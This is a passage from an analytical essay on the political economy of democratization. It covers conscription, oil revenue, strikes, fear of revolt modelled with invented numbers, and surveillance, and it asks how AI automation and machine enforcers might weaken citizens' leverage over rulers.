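In 1901 Sweden replaced its old regional regiments with a conscript army and lengthened training from 90 days to about eight months. Suffrage reformers used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote." In a reform that it confirmed in 1909, parliament gave most men the vote for the lower house but excluded those who hadn't done their military service.

Much of the old system remained. According to Ticchi and Vindigni, only 19 percent of the population could vote in 1910. In local elections the rich could still cast up to 40 votes each, and local councils chose the upper house. In December 1918 the conservatives who controlled that house accepted equal local votes and women's suffrage, and by the 1921 election more than half the population could vote.

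Ticchi and Vindigni list Sweden among the countries that adopted universal suffrage around a major war, but Sweden was neutral. It called men up to guard its borders but didn't send them to fight, and women, who gained most from the reform, weren't subject to the draft. The timing is also evidence against military service as the cause. The upper house rejected women's suffrage in the spring of 1918 and gave way before the end of the year. In between, the German monarchy collapsed and left-wing socialists in Sweden called for a republic, while the terms of conscription stayed much the same. Mobilization explains a good part of the 1909 reform but little of the 1918 one, when fear of revolt probably mattered more.

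### Armies that no longer need the masses

Rulers wanted mass armies for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles the army sizes of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 country-years of war. Before the railway, an army of millions would have stripped the land around it and starved. After 1859, when France first made significant use of trains in a war, armies averaged about 2 million more men. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent.

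After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back by about as much. States could now destroy a target from far away, and huge armies had become less useful. Onorato and colleagues treat this decline more cautiously, because great powers have fought few wars since then. Leaving both world wars out of the data also changes the railway result considerably. They did find that democracies put roughly 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms than other governments did, which is what one would expect if voters fight more willingly. (It could also mean that governments planning to draft everyone gave them the vote first.)

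The great powers had largely stopped needing mass armies decades before anyone proposed automating them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. The need for soldiers may have helped prompt rulers to concede the vote, but democracies evidently can last without that need.

An autocrat who needs soldiers can also pay them in advance, which avoids the commitment problem. After its unpopular mobilization in the autumn of 2022, Russia relied mainly on volunteers, who received high pay and large signing bonuses but no new political rights. Bonuses don't guarantee that soldiers will fight well, but they fill the ranks, and Russia's oil and gas revenue helped pay for them.

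von Knebel concludes that granting the vote as compensation for conscription will become obsolete once machines do most of the fighting. That is true almost by definition. In the near term he expects drones to reduce the need for soldiers, not to end it. Better monitoring could weaken the exchange sooner than robot soldiers do. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite has to make its soldiers willing because it can't see exactly what each of them does. If cameras and software showed officers who had fired and who had hidden, the ruler could punish the shirkers and would have less need to reward anyone, even with an army made up entirely of people.

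### Taxes, and income that nobody has to hand over

Taxpayers can hide their grain, understate their profits or leave. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien showed formally that rulers have most to gain from sharing control of policy with people whose wealth is easy to move or conceal. Suppose a ruler can collect 60 from willing taxpayers but only 40, after costs, from unwilling ones. He can let a parliament spend up to 20 on what the taxpayers want and be no worse off. If he can get the 60 from an oil field without taxpayers' cooperation, sharing power with a parliament brings him no extra revenue.

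Michael Ross tested whether oil states are less democratic in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score with its fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, allowing for income, past democracy and other differences. Oil dependence as heavy as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered the score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

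The lack of taxes is only one possible reason. Oil money also pays for police, and it can make a country rich without creating an educated urban workforce. The political scientist Carles Boix, whose work von Knebel reviews, argues that the rich have less to fear from poor voters if they can move their wealth abroad when taxes rise. An oil field can't be moved, so its owners have more reason to resist democracy.

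Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo suspected that many oil autocracies would have been autocracies even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they tracked up to 168 countries, some from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and several tests suggested a slight benefit to democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until producing countries nationalized their oil in the 1970s. When they split Haber and Menaldo's data around 1980, oil did appear to hinder democracy in the later period.

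Both sides find little harm from oil before the 1970s, so they disagree mostly about the years since. If Andersen and Ross are right about those years, oil strengthens a ruler mainly when the money goes straight to him. Their explanation of the change is plausible, but much else also changed around 1980.

Who receives the money would matter with AI too. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. If machines took over most jobs, the income would go first to the companies that owned them, much as oil income once went to foreign firms. Governments would have to tax those companies, which could move their capital abroad. Dorrell also cites a model by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15 percent tax on capital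 income in Britain cost households more than twice what it raised.

A ruler in that position would no longer need the cooperation of ordinary taxpayers, but would still need someone else's. Dorrell worries that such a government would listen to a few large firms. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) goes further and compares the power of a national strike to AI companies' power to cut off a country. A ruler would be in the position of an oil monarch only if he owned the data centres.

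### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait is evidence against the view that oil money makes parliaments pointless. Its citizens pay no income tax, and foreigners do most of the work in private firms. Yet the country elected a national assembly in 1963 and kept one, with two long interruptions, until 2024. Kuwait was never a full democracy, because the emir chose the prime minister, but the assembly could and often did question ministers and block laws.

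Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014), attributes much of this to Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when it became independent in 1961 and invaded it in 1990. Both times the ruling family badly needed its citizens' loyalty. While in exile in 1990, the family promised to restore the assembly it had shut down in 1986, and elections followed in 1992. In May 2024 a new emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

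Kuwaitis therefore had some leverage for decades that did not depend on taxes and depended little on work. It came largely from a foreign threat, so a state whose machines could defend it against its neighbours would lose that reason to court its citizens, unless it still needed their loyalty to win the support of foreign allies.

### Strikes and skilled workers

By halting production, a strike can press a ruler to extend the vote even when nobody is trying to overthrow him. In April 1893 about 200,000 Belgian workers stopped work after parliament rejected universal male suffrage. Within a week parliament gave every adult man at least one vote, with extra votes for men who had property or education, and the electorate grew tenfold. But strikes often fail. A larger Belgian strike in 1902, for equal votes, won nothing. Some of the 1893 strikers also clashed with troops, so it is hard to say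 how far parliament was moved by lost production and how far by fear of worse unrest.

Skilled workers are harder to replace and coerce than unskilled ones, so rulers of industrial economies had a reason to educate people and keep them content. This is a weak reason to grant the vote. Von Knebel points out that schooling takes decades to produce benefits, and that these spread so widely that a single factory owner would gain little. A ruler can also build schools without conceding any power. Agustina Paglayan found in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that states had generally expanded primary schooling well before they became democratic.

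Today's strikers sometimes bargain over automation itself. American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries in 2024, and settled for protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after nearly five months on strike in 2023, as Dorrell recounts. Both groups could still stop work their employers needed. But they lived in a democracy where strikes were legal, so their gains are poor evidence of what workers could win from an autocrat.

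New jobs might not restore this leverage. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* grants that people may find plenty of work if machines run the farms, factories and lorries, mostly in jobs where customers want a human being, such as therapy, teaching or live performance. But a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not bring down a government. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, and French strikes are still effective because the remaining fifth can paralyse the country. On this view, office workers have long benefited from the power of dockers and lorry drivers.

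The essay concedes that its argument is hard to falsify, because the argument predicts that democracy will look healthy until the last vital job is gone. The essay may also underrate the importance of some human jobs. A strike by nurses or childcare workers does damage now, partly because it keeps other people from working. But if nobody needed those other people's work, the same strike would hurt families and barely affect the ruler.

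### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put these arguments together in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that states funded by oil often neglect their people because they don't need healthy and educated taxpayers. AI that can do most work would put every state and large company in the same position. Firms would replace junior staff first and work upwards. Eventually powerful people would get their income from machines and have no selfish reason to look after anyone else.

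*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument in which nobody has to want the result. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because both need human workers. As AI takes over the work, a series of sensible decisions can move each institution away from what people want. This drift also spreads between institutions. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying and weaken laws that would have protected them.

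Both works mix evidence with analogy and forecast, and it helps to take the steps separately.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Rulers have given votes in return for service | Cases such as Sweden in 1909, and the link between wartime conscription and male suffrage |
| Rulers who live off oil concede less | Comparisons between countries, which Haber and Menaldo dispute |
| Income from AI would affect rulers as oil does | Analogy |
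| AI will do most of the work | Forecast |
| Rulers would withdraw rights they no longer needed to grant | Very little, and some evidence against it |

The last step matters most to people who already have the vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The great powers that gave up conscription kept universal suffrage. But Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their place in society after conscripted peasants with modern rifles proved able to defeat them. The samurai, however, were a small privileged class facing a government that wanted to spend their stipends on other things. Taking the vote from a whole electorate would be harder, at least while people still ran the police and the courts.

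A ruler who has never held free elections only has to keep refusing them, so the record of the oil states is more relevant to his case. Von Knebel thinks such a ruler might still provide basic services to keep people content, as Gulf monarchies do, and that autocracies of this kind could be the most stable of all. Carvalho describes a bleaker outcome, in which elites see no reason to fund even a basic income, but he presents it as an unlikely extreme.

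### Citizens as customers and owners

Being customers would give people little leverage once they are no longer needed as workers. If wages have disappeared, their money has to come from the state or from property, and a state that pays people an allowance has little reason to fear that they will stop spending it. Companies that own machines can also sell to one another and to the government.

Ownership is more promising, because shares in AI companies would give citizens an income that no employer could take away. But workers can withhold their labour because nobody else can do it for them, while a share is an entry in a register that the state enforces, and a ruler with automated police could cancel it. Ownership would give people leverage only if the ruler couldn't seize their assets, because they were abroad, easy to hide or useless without the owner's help. This applies Bates and Lien's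 argument about taxpayers to machines. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI widely and building tools that make people more productive, so that they keep some economic power of their own. This would work only if people with AI tools remained more useful than the tools alone.

### If machines replace the police before the workers

In the worked example, an incumbent with machine enforcers and certain victory at the polls would concede only if repression caused a loss of at least about 28. Suppose a general strike would cause a loss of 50 if people did all the work, and that this loss shrank in proportion to the share of work they did. A strike could then no longer force the incumbent to concede once machines did about 45 percent of the work.

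The loss probably wouldn't shrink so evenly. If machines ran every factory but people still repaired the power lines, the repair crews could stop everything, and their strike might cost almost as much as a general strike does now. Workers' leverage could stay high for a long time and then vanish when the last essential job was automated. Fewer people would also hold that leverage. A ruler could buy off the repair crews, as he could the engineers who maintain his AI systems, unless they cared enough about everyone else's rights to insist on a general vote.

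Automated police could also make strikes harder to organize by finding the organizers early and guarding each worker individually, which would be too expensive with human police. This would work best for jobs in which software can measure effort, such as packing boxes, and worst for jobs like diagnosing a fault, where a resentful expert can do poor work without anyone noticing. Tax evasion would also become harder if software could follow every payment. A ruler could then collect taxes from unwilling people almost as cheaply as from willing ones, and would have little reason to bargain with them even though he still needed their money.

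Machines could instead take over the economy first, while people still served as soldiers and police. Strikes would lose their force, and the ruler would have ample income from the machines to pay his guards. The guards could still refuse orders, and for a time they might be the only citizens whose cooperation he needed. They could demand votes for everybody, particularly if their relatives had lost their jobs, but they could also settle for better pay.

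## Fear of revolt

People who can no longer withhold anything a ruler needs may still be able to overthrow him, or do enough damage trying that he would rather concede. Von Knebel recounts that Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, reportedly described its purpose as "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

A ruler who fears revolt could offer money, land or cheaper bread instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that such offers fail when people expect the danger to pass, because the ruler cannot credibly commit to honoring them afterward.

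### Why promises fail when the danger will pass

Their account divides society into a rich elite that governs and a poor majority that doesn't. In most years the majority poses no threat, because a revolt is hard to organize and dangerous to join. Occasionally a war, a failed harvest or a slump makes a revolt possible. The elite can then use force, promise to share some of its income, or give everyone the vote. Sharing income would usually cost the elite less than democracy would.

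The majority has reason to distrust the elite's offer of payments, just as soldiers have reason to distrust a promised pension. The elite can stop paying once strikers run out of savings and crowds go home, and it may be years before people can threaten the elite again. If they can get only a promise, they may do better to revolt while they can. The vote is safer because abolishing elections is harder than ending a payment.

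It follows that people who can seriously threaten the elite only rarely are more likely to win the vote than people who can threaten it nearly all the time. The second group can believe the elite's promises, because the danger never goes away for long and the elite has to keep paying them.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Democratization or Repression* that small concessions may also fail because people may see them as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between force and full democracy. Automated enforcement would remove much of this difficulty if everyone could see that it worked, because nobody would mistake a concession for weakness.

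### The model in numbers

In the simplest version of the model, a revolution always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, and repression always prevents one. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | the rich as a share of the population | 0.1 |
| t | the rich's share of all income | 0.5 |
| m | share of all income that a revolution destroys | 0.45 |
| c | share of their own income that the rich lose by repressing | 0.5 or 0.05 |
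| x | tax rate that poor voters would choose | about 0.44 |
| C(x) | share of all income that taxation wastes | x²/2 |

After a revolution the poor divide what is left among themselves. This makes them better off than they are now when t is greater than m, so a revolt pays only if the rich have more to take than the revolt would destroy. The rich prefer repression to democracy when

c < [x(t − d) + dC(x)]/t.

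The right-hand side is the share of their income that the rich would lose in a democracy.

In an example society of 100 people, ten are rich and receive 450 each, and the other ninety receive 50 each, so the average income is 90. In a democracy everyone gets an equal share of the tax revenue, so poor voters gain from raising the tax rate x until the added waste outweighs the extra money they take from the rich. With this C(x), that happens at x = (t − d)/(1 − d), or about 0.44, where t is the rich's share of income and d is their share of the population. This leaves each poor person with about 59 and each rich person with about 281. The rich lose about 37.5 percent of their income, so they prefer democracy to repression only if c, the share of their income that repression would destroy, is more than about 0.375.

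A revolution that destroyed 45 percent of all income would leave each poor person with 55, compared with 50 under the present order and 59 under democracy. The poor would therefore revolt against the present order but accept democracy. The rich, who now have 450 each, would keep 281 each by conceding. They concede if repression would cost them half their income, leaving 225 each, but repress if it would cost 5 percent, leaving about 428.

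The rich might still avoid both by promising to tax themselves at 44 percent. If the poor were certain that the rich would keep this promise, it would be worth 59 to them, as much as democracy. If they thought there was only an even chance of that, the promise would be worth about 54, and they would revolt. The promise prevents a revolution only if the poor think the chance that the rich will keep it is at least about 56 percent.

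Acemoglu and Robinson also build a version with many periods, in which the elite pays only when people could revolt. This lets us calculate how believable a promise of future payments is. Suppose people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If they have a chance to revolt in one year out of ten, the payments they can expect are worth as much as a steady income of about 52, which is too little to prevent a revolt. If they have a chance in six years out of ten, the payments are worth nearly 56, and the elite can stay in power by making them.

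### What automation would change in the model

Most discussion of AI and repression concerns c, the cost of repression. In this example any fall in c below 0.375 is enough to prevent democracy. Cheapness mattered much less in the first section's example, because force there still failed three times in ten, whereas here it never fails. (Acemoglu and Robinson later allow for repression that can fail.)

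Automation could also raise m. The model defines m as lost income, but anything that makes a revolution worse for the rebels has a similar effect, including more of them dying in a fight against machines. A ruler whose income came from data centres might also be able to lock or erase his systems as he fled. That might leave the rebels with little to share, unlike peasants who seized an estate and could go on farming it.

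The two changes lead to different outcomes. In this table a promise has an even chance of being honest.

| Share of income a revolution destroys | If repression costs the rich 50 percent | If repression costs the rich 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Repression | Repression |
| 0.45 | Democracy | Repression |
| 0.47 | Promised transfers | Repression |
| 0.50 or more | Nothing | Nothing |

At 0.40, a revolution would give each poor person 60, more than democracy would, so conceding the vote wouldn't prevent a revolt and the rich repress whatever the cost. At 0.47, a revolution would give them only 53, and even an unreliable promise is enough to prevent a revolt. At 0.50, they would gain nothing by revolting, so the rich need neither concede nor repress. A country in that position would have few arrests and no visible crackdown, and its government might seem popular. The number of arrests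 would therefore be a poor measure of how much power its citizens had lost.

Suppose that machines did most of the work and that the rich owned them and received 90 percent of all income. Everyone else would gain from a revolution unless it destroyed more than 90 percent of income. But democracy would cost the rich about 83 percent of what they had, so they would accept almost any cost of repression to avoid it. Unemployment would give people a stronger reason to revolt and the rich a stronger reason to resist, and with cheap machine enforcers the rich would prevail.

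Acemoglu and Robinson conclude more generally that democracy is most likely when inequality is moderate. In the example, with c at 0.5, m at 0.45 and an even chance that promises are honest, the rich concede democracy only if their share of income is between about 49 and 58 percent. Below 45 percent, nobody wants a revolution, and between 45 and 49 percent, promises are enough to prevent one. Above 58 percent, democracy would give the poor less than a revolution would. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Singapore as a country equal enough to face little pressure for democracy, and El Salvador and apartheid South Africa as countries so unequal that their elites preferred repression for decades.

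Better tax collection might also help the rich stay in power. If software halved the waste from taxation, the best promise the rich could make would be worth 59 to each poor person instead of 54, at the same even odds. The poor would accept it, so the rich would not need to offer the vote.

The argument so far takes the threat of revolt as given. Surveillance that broke up most plots early would make threats rarer, which in the model makes the ruler's promises less believable. If repression remained difficult, a revolt that escaped surveillance would then be more likely to end in democracy. A ruler with good cameras and unreliable troops could be in that position, but only until machines replaced the troops.

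### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

In August 1830, farm labourers around Sevenoaks in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across southern England. They burned barns and haystacks, extorted money from farmers and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Many landowners and parsons received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure. Researchers have catalogued 2,818 incidents, most of them in the last months of 1830.

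At the time, no more than 3 percent of English people could vote, and Liverpool was the only large industrial city outside London with its own members of parliament. Grey's party, the Whigs, came to power that November and proposed a limited reform, which passed a House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then asked the king to call an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won comfortably.

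Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of seats that went to Whigs and their Radical allies in 1831. They allowed for how each place had voted in 1826, its members' earlier record on reform, the influence of wealthy patrons and the local economy.

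Each additional riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points. The share was about 5 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12 each) than in the quarter with the fewest. Nationally, the reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although by their figures the riots account for 5.2 of the 13.7 points, or 38 percent. Other methods gave estimates of the riots' effect two to five times as large. One of these methods used the walking time from Sevenoaks to predict the number of riots in a place, because the unrest had spread along the roads.

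The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the rioting. This is evidence against the rival explanation that labourers rioted most in places that already leaned towards reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect, so voters seem to have reacted to fires they could see or hear about from neighbours.

This is good evidence that fear can change the minds of people who hold political power, but it covers only one step in the bill's passage. The House of Lords later rejected the bill, and it passed in June 1832 only after the king promised to create enough new lords to outvote the opposition. He made that promise after riots in the industrial towns, which fits the argument about fear, but Aidt and Franck did not test this link in the same way. The Whig leaders had also favoured reform long before the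 rural riots, which helped them win votes for an existing plan. Some historians trace that plan's origins to competition within the elite. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck's earlier study of the Act, found that reform also had some popular support.

The Act also fits the model less well than it first appears, because the labourers who rioted got nothing from it. It gave the vote to town householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to better-off tenants in the countryside, and the electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In the model, the elite gives the vote to the people who threaten it, but in 1832 it gave the vote to people who might otherwise have led the rioters. This was a much smaller concession and didn't commit the elite to doing anything for the poor.

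The riots also show that the power to do damage can outlast the power to withhold work. Labourers who had lost work to machines had little to gain by striking, but they could still set fire to a barn at night, which made powerful people afraid of them for months. Their power to do damage depended on the countryside having few police. Local militias could not cope, and the riots ended only after the government sent troops. Automated surveillance of every barn might have confined the unrest to a few villages near Sevenoaks.

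### Tests in other countries

In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. They looked abroad because domestic unrest is an awkward measure of fear. People may riot at home because they expect a reform, but a revolution in a neighbouring country is unlikely to result from a reform the government has yet to make, and it can still frighten that government. It can also spread ideas and encourage reformers at home, so fear may not account for the whole effect.

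Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, conclude from this result, the British one and a study of Africa that credible threats systematically led to pre-emptive reform. The African study used drought, which leaves people with less to lose by protesting and drives many into crowded cities. The riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). Drought is the kind of temporary shock the model requires. But it also reduces a government's revenue and may make it more dependent on foreign donors, and either could lead to democratic change without fear of revolution.

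Evidence from Russia seems at first to contradict all this. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Paul Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger studied the local councils that Tsar Alexander II created in 1864. Under the law, peasants got a smaller share of the seats in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years. To check that poor records had not produced this result, Dower and colleagues predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been in a district and how divided it was by religion, and they found the same pattern.

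This result is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which frequent unrest makes a ruler's promises believable without the vote. But that explanation also implies that districts with little representation and a lot of unrest should have been treated generously afterwards, and Dower and colleagues found that later spending did not follow this pattern. The tsar may instead have been reluctant to give seats to people he distrusted. He also risked little by creating the councils, since they had no power over the national government.

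In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 one by one, asking whether demands from poorer groups had threatened the elite and helped force it to give way. They found such conflict in just over half of the transitions. Many of these took place in very unequal countries, where repression is more likely according to the model. In the transitions without such conflict, rulers gave up power for other reasons, such as splits among themselves or pressure from abroad.

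Fear of revolt seems to cause some concessions, but not all. The British and African studies give the most support to the claim that unrest moves people towards reform. There is less support for the model's distinctive claim, that people get the vote because they can't trust rulers' promises. If automated enforcement ends a ruler's fear of revolt, he loses this reason to concede whether or not Acemoglu and Robinson are right about promises. But if they are wrong, a ruler who is still somewhat afraid may find it easier than they suggest to keep people quiet with money.

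### Surveillance and protest so far

China has gone furthest in using AI against unrest, and the best evidence on its effects comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with news reports of protests and other unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places where authorities had bought more of the technology.

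They also found that the firms that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, for private customers as well as for the state. Unrest thus helped fund better tools for suppressing it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the chance of a threat stays the same from year to year. With these tools, each threat that the ruler survived could make the next one weaker, and people who waited for a better moment to revolt might never get one.

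Acts of dissent have continued to rise, however, according to counts by the China Dissent Monitor cited in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that surveillance makes protests harder to organize but does nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water. Surveillance may even add to discontent, because people who know that the state watches and censors them trust it less.

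The two findings are compatible, since facial recognition could reduce unrest in the places that use it most while grievances increased everywhere. The number of protests is also a poor measure of danger to the regime. One protest that spreads from city to city threatens the Communist Party more than a hundred separate wage disputes, and most of the disputes Carrozza and colleagues describe are local.

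The protests against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022 did spread. People in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest censorship, and some called for China's leader, Xi Jinping, to step down. Within about two weeks the government had abandoned most of its pandemic controls. The virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have brought the decision forward. Either way, the government changed a policy but gave up no power. Police later traced and detained some of the protesters, a risk people face once a crowd has gone home.

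The evidence from other countries is more general and harder to interpret. Chu and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Why does AI hinder democratization?* (2025), report that over ten years advances in AI and communications technology held back democracy in many countries. They argue that governments benefit more from these tools than activists do because governments hold tax, health and police records. This is plausible for surveillance, but the study combines AI with information technology in general, so it can't separate the effect of facial recognition from that of smartphones or social media.

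The Chinese evidence suggests that surveillance can make revolts less frequent before any machine uses force, provided that police still act on what they see. But it concerns protests, few of which had any prospect of forcing a ruler to grant free elections. None of the evidence here measures whether AI has stopped a ruler from granting them.

### Drones, sabotage and hacking

If a ruler no longer feared crowds, people might try to hurt him in other ways. Von Knebel doubts that citizens' weapons have ever done much for democracy, noting that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air force to help them overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

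This is a weak argument against the importance of revolt in general. The Swing rioters frightened landowners mainly with fire, so gun ownership would not have shown how dangerous they were. Defenders of an armed citizenry also reply, as von Knebel acknowledges, that rebels don't have to be able to win, because the prospect of heavy losses in defeating them may be enough. But many of those losses have been soldiers' deaths, which may turn the soldiers' families and comrades against the government. When rebels destroy a robot, the ruler only has to pay for a new one.

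Cheap drones look like the most promising substitute for rifles. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, resistance fighters, many of them recently students or office workers, learned to drop explosives from hobby drones. In late 2023, drones helped rebel forces overrun many army posts. The army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China, and recovered some of the territory. The election it began holding in December 2025 excluded its main opponents, so years of effective armed resistance had not produced a concession.

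Myanmar shows that ordinary people can learn to fight with drones if they have somewhere to train and a way to bring in parts. Ethnic armies that had controlled border regions for decades provided both. City dwellers under constant surveillance would have neither, and a state with automated factories could replace its losses faster than volunteers could replace theirs.

Sabotage is easier than revolt. In December 2022 somebody shot at two electrical substations in North Carolina and cut off power to about 45,000 homes and businesses, some of them for days. An automated state would need electricity, cooling and communications for its enforcers as well as its economy, so saboteurs would have many targets. But the state could guard those targets with machines and keep its own generators. Blackouts would hurt ordinary households first, and the government might find it easy to turn those households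 against the saboteurs.

Hacking is best suited to an automated opponent, because human soldiers can't be hacked. The Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian IT workers, many of them living abroad, tried to bargain this way. In January 2022 they encrypted part of the state railway's computer network and offered to restore it if the government released 50 political prisoners and kept Russian troops out of the country. The government did neither. When other Belarusians damaged railway signals to delay Russian military trains, the government arrested suspects and extended the death penalty to attempted terrorism.

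The Cyber Partisans were specialists with skills that most citizens lack. AI that writes attack software could give amateurs some of the same ability, especially if they could run a model that no government controlled. Such AI would also help defenders, and the ruler would probably have more computing power. Either side could therefore gain the advantage, but a ruler would be unwise to assume that software has no flaws.

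Even a damaging attack may give a ruler little reason to hold elections. Occasional blackouts would probably do less damage than a general strike, and even a strike might not force a concession from a ruler with machine enforcers. The ruler also has to believe that conceding will stop the attacks. A crowd that wants the vote will mostly go home once it has it, but a few anonymous saboteurs can't make promises for other saboteurs, and they may want something that most voters don't.

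A movement whose leaders can call off attacks is in a better position to bargain. From the 1960s onwards, the armed wing of the African National Congress, the main movement against white rule in South Africa, bombed power lines, fuel plants and government buildings. It never came close to defeating the army. But the organization had mass support and a recognized leadership, and in August 1990 it suspended the armed struggle while it negotiated with the government. Strikes, sanctions and unrest in the townships probably did more than the bombs to make the government negotiate, but the movement could still offer to stop the bombing in exchange for concessions.

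Automated surveillance would make an organization like that hard to build, because it needs many members who know one another and leaders people can recognize. Small, secret groups would be more likely to survive, but they are the least able to bargain for everyone. If one of them took control of the police machines, it could use them to govern and wouldn't need to bargain.

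## Expecting to win free elections, rightly or wrongly

The reasons covered so far all depend on something citizens could withhold from a ruler or do to him. A ruling party may also hold free elections because it expects to win them. If it is right, it stays in power and gives up only the guarantee of staying there. Taiwan's ruling party judged its chances correctly, but the rulers of Chile and Poland misjudged theirs and lost.

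### The bittersweet spot

Slater and Wong's theory, developed most fully in their book *From Development to Democracy* (2022), depends on two expectations a ruling party may hold. Victory confidence is the expectation that it would win free elections, and stability confidence is the expectation that order and growth would continue under democracy. A party can have one without the other. For example, it might be sure of winning but afraid that free trade unions would ruin the economy. In the concession condition, victory confidence means a high w. Stability confidence raises E and S, because office is worth more in an orderly country and losing it is less frightening.

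Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, trace this confidence to what the party achieved as a dictatorship. Decades of state-led growth gave it a record to run on and created a middle class that was wary of untested challengers. It could also expect help from electoral districts it had drawn in its own favour. A review of the book, Gammon's *Dictating democratisation* (2023), adds that these regimes had already repressed the left, which gave them less reason to fear that democracy would bring a fight over who owned what.

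A party confident of winning free elections still needs a reason to concede them. Slater and Wong think it is most likely to do so at what they call the "bittersweet spot", just after its peak, when its support has begun to slip but it is still well ahead.

Leaders can explain away some warnings more easily than others. They can blame a recession on foreigners. A drop in votes measures lost support directly, though they can still blame an unpopular candidate. Who protests and what they want matter more than the size of the crowd. If different classes march together and question the ruling party's right to govern, the party can't turn them against each other. A threat from a foreign sponsor strengthens party members who already want reform.

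Some invented numbers show why the spot is narrow. Unchecked rule is still worth 100, an overthrow −50 and elected office 70.

| | Peak | Slow decline | Steep decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that force removes the incumbent (q) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost of repression (k) | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Chance of winning free elections (w) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of losing an election (S) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
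| Holding on is worth | 88 | 58 | 25 |
| Conceding is worth | 70 | 65 | 16 |
| Choice | Hold on | Concede | Hold on |

A ruling party at its peak is certain to win free elections but still refuses to hold them, because it has little to fear and elected office is worth less to it than unchecked rule. A party in steep decline is in real danger, but it keeps resisting free elections because it would probably lose them and might then face revenge. In 2012, Slater and Wong put the rulers of Syria and Zimbabwe in this second position.

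### Taiwan from 1986 to 2000

The Kuomintang (KMT) lost China's civil war and ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Most members of its national legislature had won their seats on the mainland in the late 1940s and kept them for decades, because the party claimed to govern all of China. From 1969, voters in Taiwan could elect a small number of additional members. Opposition parties were illegal, but independents could run.

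The KMT could regularly gauge its support from these limited elections, and by the early 1980s its dominance in them had begun to wane. It had other warnings. The United States moved its embassy to Beijing in 1979, so Taiwan's supply of American weapons came to depend on goodwill in Congress. That December the police broke up a human rights rally in Kaohsiung, and military courts jailed its leaders. Voters then elected some of the prisoners' wives and lawyers. In 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered the dissident writer Henry Liu at his home in California, which lost Taiwan some of its goodwill in Congress.

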